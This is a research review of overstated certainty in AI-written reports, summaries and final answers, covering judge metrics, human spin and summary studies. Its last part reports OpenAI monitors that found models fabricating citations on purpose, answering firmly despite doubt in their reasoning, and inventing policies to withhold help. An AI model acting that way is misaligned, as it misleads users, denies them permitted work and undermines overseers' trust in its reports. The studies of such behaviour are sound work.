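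The figure for longer texts better indicates how well a judge would score reports. It probably also comes from a fairer test, because the prompt's examples include survey phrases with their survey scores, so the short test partly measures whether the judge can copy from its instructions. The examples are also inconsistent with each other. One scientific sentence containing "are likely to play key roles" is scored 0.267, although readers in the survey put "likely" at about 0.70.

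Small changes to the setup can matter a great deal. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) found that the original prompt from Yona and colleagues reached a correlation of only 0.210 on a short test, against 0.665 for a revised prompt and the judge chosen for the study. In the tests by Gani and colleagues, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite went from 0.436 to 0.827 when it scored 20 short texts in one prompt instead of one at a time. Newer judges aren't reliably better. Liu and Cohan compared eight judges, all now old, on the long texts, and Gemini 2.0 Flash had the highest correlation at 0.680, ahead of Gemini 3 Flash at 0.617 and GPT-5 at 0.554.

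Fine-tuning a large model on human ratings does not clearly help with scoring longer texts. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024), the source of the long texts, found that a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on such ratings was the best of the scorers it compared. But Liu and colleagues got about the same error from Gemini 2.0 Flash with a prompt alone.

Judges may do better at comparing two texts than at scoring one. In *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style* (2025), a judge picked which of two paper abstracts made stronger claims, and its choice matched the majority of human annotators 88.4% of the time. An analyst could use the same method to compare a claim in the body of a report with its restatement in the conclusion. This would show which version is stronger, but not by how much.

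Two kinds of sentence need special treatment with any of these tools:

- **Denials.** The survey puts "highly unlikely" at 5%, so a judge following it would give "Later starts are highly unlikely to harm grades" a score near 0, although this is a firm conclusion. The analyst should first restate it as the claim that the writer favors, "Later starts do not harm grades", which then scores 0.95.
- **Refusals to conclude.** "The evidence does not settle the question" makes no claim about school hours. Giving it a score of 1, as the prompt used by Gani and colleagues does, would turn a cautious ending into a severe overstatement. It is better to leave such sentences out and count them separately.

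### Finding the support and estimating its strength

The next step is to link each conclusion to the body passages that bear on it. *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (2025) deals with a similar structure, because the opening of a Wikipedia article summarizes the rest. It extracts claims from the opening and the body separately and rewrites each one to make sense on its own. An analyst can do the same with a report's conclusion and body.

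A simple matcher selects the body claims whose embeddings are closest to the conclusion's. This works for finding candidates, but closeness mostly reflects the topic. "Later starts raised attendance" and "Later starts did not raise attendance" have similar embeddings, and a passage that only repeats another will look like an excellent match. A person or an LLM judge should therefore read each candidate and record whether it supports the conclusion, counts against it, repeats another passage, or resolves an earlier doubt. They should also record whether the conclusion requires all of the passages to be true or each is separate evidence for it.

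LLM judges seem fairly good at deciding whether or not a source sentence supports a claim. Metropolitansky and Larson labeled 80 extracted claims this way, and GPT-4o's labels differed from theirs on five. The labels from an older model built for this kind of inference differed on 12 or 32, depending on its setup. But judging whether a sentence fully implies a claim is easier than judging how probable several uncertain findings make it.

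To estimate warranted confidence, the judge should see the linked passages and a neutral version of the question, such as "Do later starts improve attendance in secondary schools?" If it saw the original conclusion, the confident wording might influence its answer. The prompt should tell it to accept the passages as written and ignore what it knows about the subject. Asking directly for a probability is quick, but errors are easier to find when the judge estimates the components: the starting odds, the strength of each finding, any shared sources, and the chance that a result extends to a wider group. The analyst can then combine these using the probability rules from the previous section. No survey can supply these numbers, because they differ for every body of evidence, so giving a range is more honest than giving a single figure.

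### Scores for a whole data set

Most published scores compare decisiveness with internal confidence rather than with warranted confidence, but the same arithmetic applies to both. Yona and colleagues define faithful response uncertainty by taking the gap between decisiveness and confidence for each claim, ignoring its sign, and subtracting the average gap from 1. Gani and colleagues apply the formula to each step *s* of a reasoning trace:

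F(*s*) = 1 − |D(*s*) − C(*s*)|

A step scores 1 when its decisiveness matches its internal confidence exactly. A step with a decisiveness of 0.9 and an internal confidence of 0.6 scores 0.7.

A plain average of these scores can overrate a model that is usually confident. A model that always sounds certain and whose internal confidence averages 0.9 scores 0.9 without ever adjusting its wording. Yona and colleagues therefore introduced a conditional average, cMFG. It sorts answers by confidence into ten equal-width bins from 0 to 1, averages F within each bin, and then averages the bins, so a bin with a few uncertain answers counts as much as one with many confident answers.

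Weighting bins equally causes trouble when a model never uses part of the confidence scale. Suppose 90 of 100 answers have a confidence between 0.9 and 1 and an average F of 0.95, while the other ten are spread between 0.5 and 0.9 and have an average F of 0.60. The plain average F is 0.915. For cMFG, the bottom five bins are empty, and the score is 0.67 if they are left out but 0.34 if they count as zero. Four of the five filled bins also contain only two or three answers each.

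Gani and colleagues proposed a variant, cMFG\*, that puts the same number of answers in each bin and weights each bin by the width of the confidence range it covers. In the example, nine bins share the range from 0.9 to 1, and the last covers 0.5 to 0.9. The score is (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.60) / 0.5, or 0.67. No bin is empty, and each average comes from ten answers.

A model whose wording is unrelated to its confidence can score above 0.5 on cMFG, the score Yona and colleagues give for such a model. A model that always sounds certain does score 0.5, because F then equals C, which averages 0.5 across the scale. For single-claim answers, a model that always uses the same decisiveness *d* has an expected score of 0.5 + *d* − *d*². A model that added "probably" to every answer (*d* = 0.7) would score 0.71, and one that always said "about even" (*d* = 0.5) would score 0.75. Yona and colleagues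 also give 0.5 for random decisiveness, but random values spread evenly from 0 to 1 would score 0.67.

The problem is worse for cMFG\*, which covers only the range of confidence that a model uses. If confidence runs from 0.6 to 1, a constant decisiveness of 0.8 scores 0.9. A high score alone therefore doesn't show that wording follows confidence. A better test is to shuffle the decisiveness scores among the answers many times, recalculate the score each time, and check whether the real score is clearly higher than the shuffled ones.

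F also doesn't show the direction of the error. If confidence is 0.6, decisiveness scores of 0.9 and 0.3 both give an F of 0.7, although the first is too high and the second too low. Gani and colleagues report the direction separately. When they estimated confidence from hidden states, decisiveness was below confidence in 65% of cases and above it in 27%. A reader who saw only a low F score might easily assume that the wording was more often too decisive.

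To measure overstatement, an analyst can replace C in the formula with the warranted confidence, W, and keep the sign of the difference, so that each conclusion scores D − W. Averaging the scores within each report before averaging across reports prevents a report with 20 conclusions from counting more than one with two.

### One report from text to score

Suppose the school board receives a new report whose body makes six claims:

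1. In a trial at two Danish schools, later starts raised attendance among pupils aged 15 to 17.
2. A ministry briefing describes higher attendance at the same two schools after the change.
3. A separate trial in Norway found higher attendance among pupils aged 15 to 17 who started later.
4. The council is highly likely to fund the change.
5. The bus company is almost certain to have new routes ready by September.
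6. The teachers' union is almost certain to accept the new hours.

It ends: "Later starts improve attendance in secondary schools, and our schools may be able to start later in September."

The extractor splits the last sentence into two conclusions, one about attendance and one about September. The judge scores the attendance conclusion 0.95 for decisiveness because it has no hedge, and the September conclusion 0.50 because it is hedged with "may".

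The matcher links claims 1–3 to the attendance conclusion and marks claim 2 as a repeat of claim 1. It links claims 4–6 to the September conclusion and marks all three as necessary for it.

For attendance, suppose that the odds of an effect start even and that each of the two trials triples them. The odds become 9 to 1, a probability of 0.90, but only for pupils aged 15 to 17. Suppose also that if the effect is real for those pupils, there is a 70% chance that it holds for secondary schools in general, and if it isn't, a 10% chance. The warranted confidence in an effect for secondary schools in general is then 0.90 × 0.7 + 0.10 × 0.1, or 0.64.

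For September, the survey medians are 0.90 for "highly likely" and 0.95 for "almost certain". If the three steps are independent, the warranted confidence is 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.95, or 0.81.

| Conclusion | Decisiveness | Warranted confidence | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attendance | 0.95 | 0.64 | +0.31 |
| September | 0.50 | 0.81 | −0.31 |

The signed average is 0.00 because the report overstates the benefit and understates how soon the schools could have it, and the two errors cancel. The average of the absolute values is 0.31, which would be 0.69 on the F scale.

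Some of these numbers are guesses, so the analyst should vary them. The overstatement falls from 0.49 to 0.13 as the chance that the attendance effect extends to other pupils rises from 50% to 90%. The judge's typical error on long texts is 0.19, so the attendance conclusion can be called an overstatement only if that chance is not very high. The September result depends less on the guesses. Giving each phrase the value at the low or high end of the survey's middle range puts the warranted confidence between 0.65 and 0.91, well above 0.50. Dropping the assumption of independence also makes little difference, because the probability stays between 0.80 and 0.90.

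### How errors change the result

If the judge overlooks the scope limit "among pupils aged 15 to 17", it treats the two trials as evidence about all secondary schools. The warranted confidence rises to 0.90, and the overstatement falls from 0.31 to 0.05. The report's signed average becomes −0.13, so a report that makes an unsupported claim about younger pupils looks too cautious. This mistake can't be detected from the conclusion's wording.

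A matcher that keeps only the two closest passages could easily make the wrong match by choosing claims 1 and 2, which describe the same trial in similar words, and dropping the Norwegian trial. A judge that detects the repetition would then have evidence from only one trial. The odds would be 3 to 1, the warranted confidence 0.55, and the overstatement 0.40.

A judge that mistakenly counted claims 1 and 2 as separate trials would get odds of 9 to 1 and still arrive at the correct overstatement of 0.31, because two errors would cancel out. An analyst who compared only the final score with a human's would conclude that the system worked, but it would fail on the next report whose trials weren't balanced in the same way.

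A judge model may share the writer's biases. A model that habitually writes "improve" for weak evidence may also read "improve" as a modest claim, and score its strength at 0.80 instead of 0.95. If it generalizes too readily when it writes, it may also be too ready to accept that a result from older pupils applies to all pupils. If it puts the chance of that at 90% instead of 70%, the warranted confidence becomes 0.82. The difference is then −0.02, so the judge finds no overstatement. Averaging 20 runs of the judge would not help, because every run would share the same bias.

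| Case | Attendance difference | Signed average | Average without signs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No error | +0.31 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| Scope limit missed | +0.05 | −0.13 | 0.18 |
| Norwegian trial missed | +0.40 | +0.04 | 0.36 |
| Judge shares the writer's biases | −0.02 | −0.17 | 0.17 |

The numbers for the biased judge are invented, and real judges may have less in common with the writer or score it more harshly. But the risk applies to published work too. Gani and colleagues acknowledge that decisiveness scores may inherit the judge's biases. Their judge came from a different developer than the models it scored, but in the studies by Yona and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues, the judge was one of the models being tested. Using judges from several developers helps, although models trained on similar text could still make similar mistakes.

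### What a human validation set would need

Human ratings can show whether a judge is good enough only if they cover the task it will perform. The ratings described above mostly cover short answers or general texts. A suitable set should contain whole reports written by people and by several models, including models from the judge's own family. The reports should include many firm conclusions, both justified and unjustified, and some that are too cautious. Researchers can also test the judge by altering a report. If they delete "among pupils aged 15 to 17" from the conclusion of a sound report, the measured overstatement should rise.

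People should rate each step separately, or errors that cancel each other out will go unnoticed. One group could mark the claims and link each one to its supporting passages. A second group could read only the conclusions and say how probable they sound. A third, with some knowledge of statistics, could read only the linked passages and estimate how much confidence they warrant. Keeping the last two groups apart prevents a confident conclusion from influencing the estimate of its support.

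Raters need practice, and each item needs several raters. When Metropolitansky and Larson had three annotators decide which sentences contained factual claims, agreement rose from 0.44 in the first practice round to 0.72 in the final one, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The data set should also preserve any disagreement that remains. Tao and colleagues discarded ratings more than one standard deviation from the average of their most reliable annotators, which removes careless answers but also sincere ones from readers who understand "probably" differently.

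A judge should be tested on different texts from those used to choose it. Liu and colleagues compared many combinations of judge and prompt and reported the winner's correlation on the same texts, which tends to make the winner look better than it is. At least part of the test should contain none of the hedges that appear in the judge's prompt.

Finally, the validation has to report the judge's average signed error as well as its correlation with human ratings. A judge that scored every conclusion 0.2 too low would still correlate perfectly with those ratings, but it would miss 0.2 of overstatement in every report. With a typical error of 0.19, estimating the average error to within 0.02 takes about 350 independently rated conclusions, and more if many come from the same reports.

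## Summaries compared with the texts they summarize

Model-written summaries often make stronger claims than their sources. Human-written summaries do too, and models learn from human text, so models' rate of overstatement should be compared with the human rate.

### Spin, press releases and a declassified estimate

Medical researchers use "spin" for reporting that makes a treatment look better than the trial's results do. *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results* (Boutron and colleagues, 2010) looked for spin in 72 reports of trials whose main result was not statistically significant, meaning that chance could easily explain the difference between the groups of patients. The 72 came from 616 reports of trials published in December 2006. Two readers checked each paper with a standard form.

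| Section | Papers with spin (of 72) | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Title | 13 | 18.0% |
| Results, main text | 21 | 29.2% |
| Discussion, main text | 31 | 43.1% |
| Conclusions, main text | 36 | 50.0% |
| Results, abstract | 27 | 37.5% |
| Conclusions, abstract | 42 | 58.3% |

In both the main text and the abstract, 15 more papers had spin in the conclusions than in the results. For each of these sections, only 6 more papers had spin in the abstract than in the main text. These authors therefore overstated mostly when they moved from reporting results to drawing conclusions, which is also the step that matters in a model-written report. They had more reason to overstate than most authors, because their main results were disappointing.

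Spin is still common. *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials*, a 2026 review of trials in a blood cancer, found it in 25 of 71 trials, usually as optimistic wording, such as calling a non-significant result "encouraging".

Universities also overstate research when they announce it to the press. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) compared 462 press releases on health research, issued by 20 leading UK universities in 2011, with the original papers and counted claims that went beyond the paper as exaggerated. Of the press releases in which each kind of exaggeration was possible, 40% gave more direct advice than the paper, 33% made a stronger causal claim from a correlation, and 36% drew firmer conclusions about humans from research on animals,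 cells or simulations.

The coders rated causal claims on a seven-point scale. "Drinking wine is associated with increased cancer rates" ranks below "drinking wine might increase cancer risk", and "drinking wine increases cancer risk" ranks highest. The second sentence is stronger than the first, despite the hedge "might", because it introduces a cause. Counting hedging words would therefore rank these two sentences in the wrong order.

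News stories usually matched the press release. When a release exaggerated a causal claim, 81% of the stories did too, compared with 18% when it didn't. This doesn't prove that the releases misled the journalists, since some findings may tempt everyone to exaggerate. Exaggerated releases did not clearly get more coverage, so the universities may have gained little from them. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, report that exaggerated causal claims in press releases later became less common, which suggests that the human baseline can change.

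A well-known case from outside science shows how an ordinary edit can remove doubt. In October 2002, US intelligence agencies produced a classified estimate of Iraq's weapons programs and a public version, known as the white paper. The Senate Intelligence Committee compared the two in its 2004 report, and the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document* reprinted some of the changes:

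- The classified text began "We assess that Baghdad has begun renewed production" of several chemical agents. The white paper dropped "We assess that".
- The classified text admitted to having "little specific information" on Iraq's chemical stockpile. The white paper left this out and gave an estimate of a few hundred metric tons.
- A footnote in which the US Air Force's intelligence director disagreed about the purpose of Iraqi drones disappeared.
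- The white paper added "potentially against the U.S. homeland" to a sentence about biological weapons.

The white paper also attributed to "most intelligence specialists" the view that Iraq's aluminum tubes were for a nuclear program. According to the committee, the four agencies that analyze intelligence from all sources had split two to two on this question.

The official in charge told the committee that he had avoided "we" for style, because the paper might appear without a named author. But a 1998 white paper had used "we" only once and still expressed doubt, with phrases such as "the evidence strongly suggests" and "Iraq probably". The Iraq estimate is a single case, so it can't show how often this happens. It does show that a writer can present a judgment as fact while intending only to tidy the prose, and people often ask models to rewrite for style.

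### Abstracts as a source for models

A model that summarizes an abstract faithfully will repeat any overstatement in it. Because of paywalls, the abstract may be the only part of an article a model has read. To test how misleading this could be, Thelwall compared abstracts, discussions and conclusions. In six of eight journals, the claims were weakest in the discussion.

The scoring model, GPT-OSS 120B, read each full article and identified its main result before rating the sections, so the three scores were more likely to refer to the same claim. About 14,000 articles had all three sections, with journal totals ranging from 193 in *Humanities* to 2,955 in *Healthcare*.

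Claims were strongest in the formal sciences, where a proof may need no hedge, and weakest in the humanities and social sciences. The gap between sections followed a different pattern, with similar scores across sections in humanities and social science journals but stronger claims in the abstract than in the discussion in fields such as agronomy, electronics and chemistry. In *Healthcare*, the abstract made the strongest claims of all. A system that reads only abstracts would therefore judge the strength of a typical social science paper's claims roughly correctly but overestimate it for a typical medical paper.

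Thelwall argues that human ratings are unnecessary here because the question is how a model reads the text. However, the model saw all three sections at once and may have learned to associate abstracts, more than discussions, with firm claims. Scoring each section separately, without its heading, would show whether this affected the results. The study also didn't test whether summaries written from abstracts make stronger claims than those written from full articles.

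In *Caught in the Web of Words*, Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested how spin in an abstract affects models' ratings of a treatment. They used 30 abstracts of cancer trials that contained spin, and versions of the same abstracts that earlier researchers had rewritten without it, keeping each within 25 words of its original length. For each version, 22 models rated how beneficial the treatment would be, from 0 to 10. Human experts in the earlier research had rated the treatment 0.71 points higher when the abstract contained spin, and the difference was larger for every model.

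The spin also carried over into the models' plain-language summaries. Three models judged these summaries and rated the treatment 2.5 to 4.3 points higher when the summary came from a spun abstract. Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified spin with 97% accuracy when asked, yet spin swayed its ratings more than it swayed the experts'.

Wording may not explain all of this difference. In the pair of abstracts that Yun and colleagues print, the neutral version also reports an extra outcome on which the treatment did no better, so a model that rated the treatment lower after reading that version may have been responding to the added result. All 22 models are also now old.

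Abstracts may also be getting firmer. *SciZoom* (2026) counted hedges in machine learning abstracts from before and after language models came into wide use, and found that they fell from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words. Assertive words such as "demonstrate" and "outperform" stayed level at about 9.3. The paper treats this as a sign that authors become less cautious when they write with a model's help. The decline could also be part of an older trend. Thelwall cites a count of 2,652 articles in *Science* in which hedging declined between 1997 and 2021, mostly before such help existed. If models are partly responsible, newer models are learning from abstracts that older models made firmer.

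### Ten models and 4,900 summaries

In the largest experiment on models' summaries of science, Peters and Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries with the original texts. The models summarized 100 full medical articles and 200 abstracts, half from leading medical journals and half from general science journals such as *Nature* and *Science*. Peters and Chin-Yee began with four models that were popular in early 2024 and added six newer ones in March 2025.

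Two coders classified the conclusions of every text as generalized or restricted. A generalized conclusion gave the result in the present tense, recommended an action, or was a generic. A generic is a statement about a whole category with no quantity, such as "parental warmth is protective". A restricted conclusion described in the past tense what happened to a specific or quantified group. A third researcher, who did not know which texts came from models, separately coded 100 of the texts. Agreement ranged from 0.79 to 0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

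The table gives the number of generalized conclusions in each model's summaries of the 100 medical abstracts. The abstracts themselves had 20. Some models received only the simple request for a summary. Others also received a prompt to work step by step and another not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Model | Simple request | Step by step | No inaccuracies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
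| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| Llama 2 70B | 51 | not tested | not tested |
| Claude 2 | 19 | not tested | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | not tested | not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | not tested | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |

Eighty of the medical abstracts had restricted conclusions, and Llama 3.3 broadened 71 of them when given the simple request. Narrowing was rare. ChatGPT-4o broadened 48 of the 80 restricted conclusions but narrowed only 3 of the 20 generalized ones. Fewer of the general science abstracts had conclusions that could be broadened, because 88 of those 100 were already generalized.

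Peters and Chin-Yee conclude that newer models tended to be worse. The two Llama models are the fairest comparison, because both ran through the same kind of interface at the same setting, and the number of generalized conclusions rose from 51 to 89. The evidence from OpenAI's models is mixed, since ChatGPT-4o had more generalized conclusions than GPT-4 Turbo, but ChatGPT-4.5 had fewer.

They also recommend Claude for summarizing science because its summaries did not differ significantly from the originals. This could mislead readers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's summaries contained 40 generalized conclusions where the original abstracts contained 20, and a test that narrowly misses significance does not show that there is no difference.

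Peters and Chin-Yee compared the models' summaries of the 100 medical articles with human-written ones from *NEJM Journal Watch*, where medical experts summarize research for other doctors. The human-written summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they contained generalized conclusions. The odds of a generalized conclusion were 4.85 times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the human-written ones (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

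The paper's abstract describes this result as "nearly five times more likely", which readers could easily misunderstand, because 4.85 is a ratio of odds, not probabilities. If 30% of the human summaries had generalized conclusions, an odds ratio of 4.85 would put the models at about 68%, a little over twice the human rate. The comparison also left out Claude, which had done best on the abstracts. Specialists wrote the human summaries for other specialists, and the models would probably have compared better with summaries from a university press office.

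Most models generalized more when told not to introduce inaccuracies. Across the abstract summaries, this instruction roughly doubled the odds of a generalized conclusion. DeepSeek's figure rose from 46 to 87, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 31 to 24. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest a parallel with people who can't stop thinking of an elephant after being told not to. A simpler possibility is that the instruction didn't mention scope. "The drug reduces pain" may seem an accurate summary of a trial in which the drug reduced pain, so telling a model to avoid inaccuracies would not lead it to change the sentence.

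### Kinds of strengthening

The coding in that experiment covers changes in scope, changes in tense, and added advice, but not lost hedges. Belem and colleagues studied changes in certainty. The first example in the table is shortened from one they made up to explain the idea, and the other three are real summaries from Peters and Chin-Yee.

| Change | Source text | Summary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hedge lost | X "may cause" Y. | X "causes" Y. |
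| Past tense turned into present | Drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" early heartbeats than avoiding caffeine. | Coffee "does not significantly increase" early heartbeats. |
| Finding turned into recommendation | The results support using the Mediterranean diet to prevent further heart disease. | The diet "should be considered as a preferred dietary approach" for these patients. |
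| Sample turned into population | Disinformation harmed "participants' climate change beliefs". | Disinformation undermines "individuals' beliefs in climate change". |

Generalized claims and tense changes were more common than added recommendations. With the simple request, the four older models turned a claim about a specific or quantified group into a generic one in 6.5% to 26.5% of their summaries of the 200 abstracts. They moved from past to present tense in 5% to 21.5%. They added a recommendation in only 1.5% to 3%, and removed one slightly more often.

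A summary can also broaden a claim while adding a hedge. One abstract reported that patients who took aspirin after a hip or knee replacement had more blood clots than those who took enoxaparin. Llama 3.3 wrote that the study "suggests that enoxaparin is more effective than aspirin". The word "suggests" makes the claim less certain, but the present tense extends it beyond the patients in the trial. Peters and Chin-Yee note that the broader claims often contained such hedges.

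Some of these changes are small. The source in the Mediterranean diet example already came close to a recommendation, and changing "was associated with" to "is associated with" may seem like a matter of style. Peters and Chin-Yee measured whether summaries were faithful to their sources and did not check whether the evidence justified the broader claims. Their rates therefore include some conclusions that a good trial would support, and don't measure how often summaries claim more than the evidence warrants.

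*Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence against one defense of the models, that they use generics loosely to mean "in this study" or "often". In the study, 432 people, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 rated how broadly one-sentence research findings applied and how credible they were. Laypeople rated generics as broader and more credible than most scientists did, and the models gave higher ratings still, although the researchers had predicted that laypeople would give the highest. A rating task can't show why a model writes a generic in a summary, but this one gives no sign that models treat generics as modest claims.

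### Newer models

The rates from Peters and Chin-Yee describe models from 2023 to early 2025, so applying them to current models would require a new test. The closest evidence on newer models comes from Belem and colleagues. They used a different measure, in which an LLM judge compared each rewritten text with its source and decided which sounded more certain.

The researchers asked models to rewrite 397 single-sentence scientific findings as if for *The New York Times*. The table shows the results for the most capable model they tested from each of three developers.

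| Model | More certain than the source | Less certain than the source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 31.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7% | 24.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9% | 19.6% |

All three models often changed how certain a finding sounded, but GPT-5.4 weakened findings about twice as often as it strengthened them, so the claim that models overstate does not hold for it on this task. The request for a newspaper style may explain part of the change, because journalists write more firmly than scientists. However, the same judge found a change in only 23.9% of the news sentences that people had written about these findings. Those people were not following the same instructions, so the comparison is rough.

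Models strengthened claims more consistently when they worked with longer texts. In tasks based on 500 whole abstracts, which included summarizing them, five smaller models made 11% to 23% of the matched claims more certain and only 2% to 4% less certain. Llama 3.3, which had strengthened and weakened single scientific sentences about equally often, strengthened claims in these tasks 3.6 times as often as it weakened them. Belem and colleagues call these results initial evidence because they had not fully checked the judge against people on longer texts.

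The models changed radiology reports less. In tasks based on whole reports, they altered the certainty of only 2% to 5% of the sentences. Belem and colleagues suggest that a model's training data may include many statements similar to a given scientific finding, leading the model to reuse familiar wording, whereas it has no prior information about a particular patient's X-ray.

However, the changes can accumulate. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased single sentences from radiology reports, 20% became more certain after one round. After it had paraphrased its own output five times, 40% were more certain than the original. Paraphrases of scientific findings changed mostly in the first round and then leveled off. Accumulation matters for systems that write reports in stages, where one model call condenses what another has already condensed.

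Belem and colleagues also tried more specific instructions. Telling models to preserve the meaning and avoid unsupported content reduced the number of changes, but the models still strengthened claims more often than they weakened them. When also told to preserve the original certainty, the models strengthened and weakened claims about equally often, but about 40% of the rewrites still differed from their source. Unlike the accuracy prompt in the earlier experiment, these instructions did not backfire, perhaps because the last one explicitly mentioned certainty.

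The two studies had conflicting results on temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a generalized conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7, and they recommend the lower setting. Belem and colleagues found that a temperature of 0 led to more changes in certainty, mostly increases. Both results could be right, since the models, tasks and measures all differed, but lowering the temperature is not a reliable fix.

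Even models as recent as Claude Opus 5.5 produce related faults when they write research reports that cite many documents. Singha Roy and colleagues call two of these faults "scope expansion" and "premature closure", which a later section covers in detail.

### Whether shorter texts have to make stronger claims

The most natural objection to all these studies is that a summary has to leave something out, and qualifiers are easy to cut because the sentence still makes sense without them. On this view, the gap between a source and its summary comes from the word limit, and any writer would produce it.

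But a narrower claim often takes no extra space, as in the school report. Llama 3.3's summary of one diabetes trial called the drug dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for improving glycaemic control (control of blood sugar) in youths with type 2 diabetes. The full claim took 18 words. A narrower version takes 16 and includes the comparison, the duration and the past tense: "Dulaglutide improved glycaemic control more than placebo over 26 weeks in youths with type 2 diabetes." This version leaves out safety, but a writer who is short of space can drop a claim rather than a qualifier.

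The objection also fails to explain changes in texts that didn't need to get shorter. When Belem and colleagues asked models only to paraphrase a scientific finding, the paraphrase differed in certainty from the source in 37.5% to 64% of cases. They also checked whether models were dropping hedges to save words, by controlling for length and comparing texts of matched length. Length did not fully explain the effect, though it may account for some of it.

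Human summaries are a more direct test of whether brevity forces writers to generalize. If it did, the summaries in *NEJM Journal Watch* would also have been more general than the articles, and they were not significantly so. But Peters and Chin-Yee matched the summaries by article, not by length, and their statistical analysis doesn't include word count. If the models' summaries were much shorter, compression could still explain part of the difference.

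A stricter experiment would give people and models the same articles and the same word limit, and have coders judge the summaries without knowing who wrote them. Length could not then explain any remaining gap between people and models. If the gap disappeared, the models would be no worse than people at summarizing within that limit, but their summaries could still contain stronger claims than the articles.

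## Final answers compared with the reasoning before them

A reasoning model writes a trace before each answer, and the answer condenses that trace. The answer may be a single firm sentence even when the trace contains pages of doubt.

But a trace is a rougher standard for comparison than a journal article, because the model uses it to try out guesses. Like a report's conclusion, the answer can leave out doubts that the earlier text settled. To compare the two fairly, researchers have to identify the doubts that were still open when the trace ended and check that they were real, since a model may write "wait" and "maybe" out of habit.

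### OpenAI's monitors

OpenAI (2024) compared answers with reasoning traces when it released o1-preview, an early version of its o1 reasoning model. It prompted GPT-4o to check each trace and answer for deception, defined as knowingly giving the user wrong information or omitting something crucial in a way that could mislead. GPT-4o flagged 811 of 102,443 responses to synthetic prompts. OpenAI grouped the flagged responses by the reason GPT-4o gave and labeled 18 of them, or 0.02% of all responses, as overconfident answers, meaning that the answer was confident although the trace contained evidence of uncertainty.

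In OpenAI's example, a user asked for a word that fitted six hints about where it appeared, including two rulebooks. In the trace, o1-preview drafted an answer with the word "Magic", then wrote that "we cannot be sure" it was correct and that someone would need to check the sources. The trace also included "Battle" and "Hope" as possible answers. The final answer was "Magic", with no mention of the doubt or the alternatives, and it added the supporting claim that articles in one of the sources commonly discuss the term.

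A monitor that looks for deliberate deception can easily miss an answer that merely drops a "probably", so the 0.02% rate is not an estimate of how often answers overstate. The categories also overlap. In another example, a user wanted more references for brownie recipes. The model noted in its trace that it could not retrieve web addresses and "should format plausible ones", and its answer listed a dozen references that do not exist. OpenAI classed this as an intentional hallucination, but the answer also sounds far more certain than the trace. Counting all 389 intentional hallucinations along with the 18 overconfident answers would raise the rate about twentyfold, to 0.40%.

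OpenAI had validated the monitor only on a small internal set of examples, where it was 92% accurate. If it had wrongly flagged 8% of honest responses in the main test, it would have flagged about 8,000, ten times as many as it did. So probably either the monitor missed deceptive responses more often than it raised false alarms, or the validation examples were harder. OpenAI doesn't give a miss rate, and a miss rate for deception in general would not show how many overconfident answers the monitor missed.

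The denominator is also a problem, because most prompts may have raised no serious doubt for the answers to omit. A more useful rate would divide the overconfident answers by the number of traces that ended in doubt, which OpenAI did not count. The 18 overconfident answers would be 1.8% of 1,000 such traces, but 18% of 100.

OpenAI (2024) repeated the test in December on the full o1 model, with the same number of responses but different categories.

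| Category | o1-preview, September | o1, December |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All flagged responses | 811 (0.79%) | 180 (0.17%) |
| Intentional hallucinations | 389 | 43 |
| Unintentional hallucinations | 183 | no such category |
| Overconfident answers | 18 | no such category |
| Hallucinated policies | no such category | 91 |
| Other | 221 | 46 |

A hallucinated policy is a rule the model made up, such as a ban on helping with university applications, and then obeyed by withholding an answer. Overconfidence may have no category because the monitor found no overconfident answers, or because OpenAI put the few it found under "other". The drop in flagged responses therefore doesn't show that o1 was better at conveying its doubts.

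OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) defines deception in a later way that fits overstatement more closely, as an answer that misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or the actions it took. In tests before release, monitors that read the reasoning traces found deception in 1.6% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's responses to real users. OpenAI gives only this total, which combines overconfidence relative to the reasoning with other categories such as invented citations and false accounts of tool use. The monitors therefore found overconfidence in at most 1.6% of responses, though they may have missed some cases. The rate is not evidence that deception has risen since 2024, because the prompts, the definition and the monitors had all changed.

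One of the accompanying tests suggests a possible cause. When OpenAI removed the images from questions about charts, GPT-5.2 Thinking was more likely than earlier models to invent an answer. OpenAI attributes part of this to prompts with strict formats, such as "Only output an integer". A model that follows such an instruction can't express doubt in its answer, even if it did so in its reasoning. A fixed report template can create the same problem.

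OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes a test that used real conversations with GPT-5.2 Thinking. OpenAI had GPT-5.4 Thinking write a new final reply to each conversation, then automatically labeled the new replies, including for deception. This method avoids synthetic prompts and allows a comparison before release. OpenAI uses the rates from these labels mainly to detect large increases, so they are not precise estimates of how often answers misrepresent the reasoning.

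### Speculation that reaches the answer

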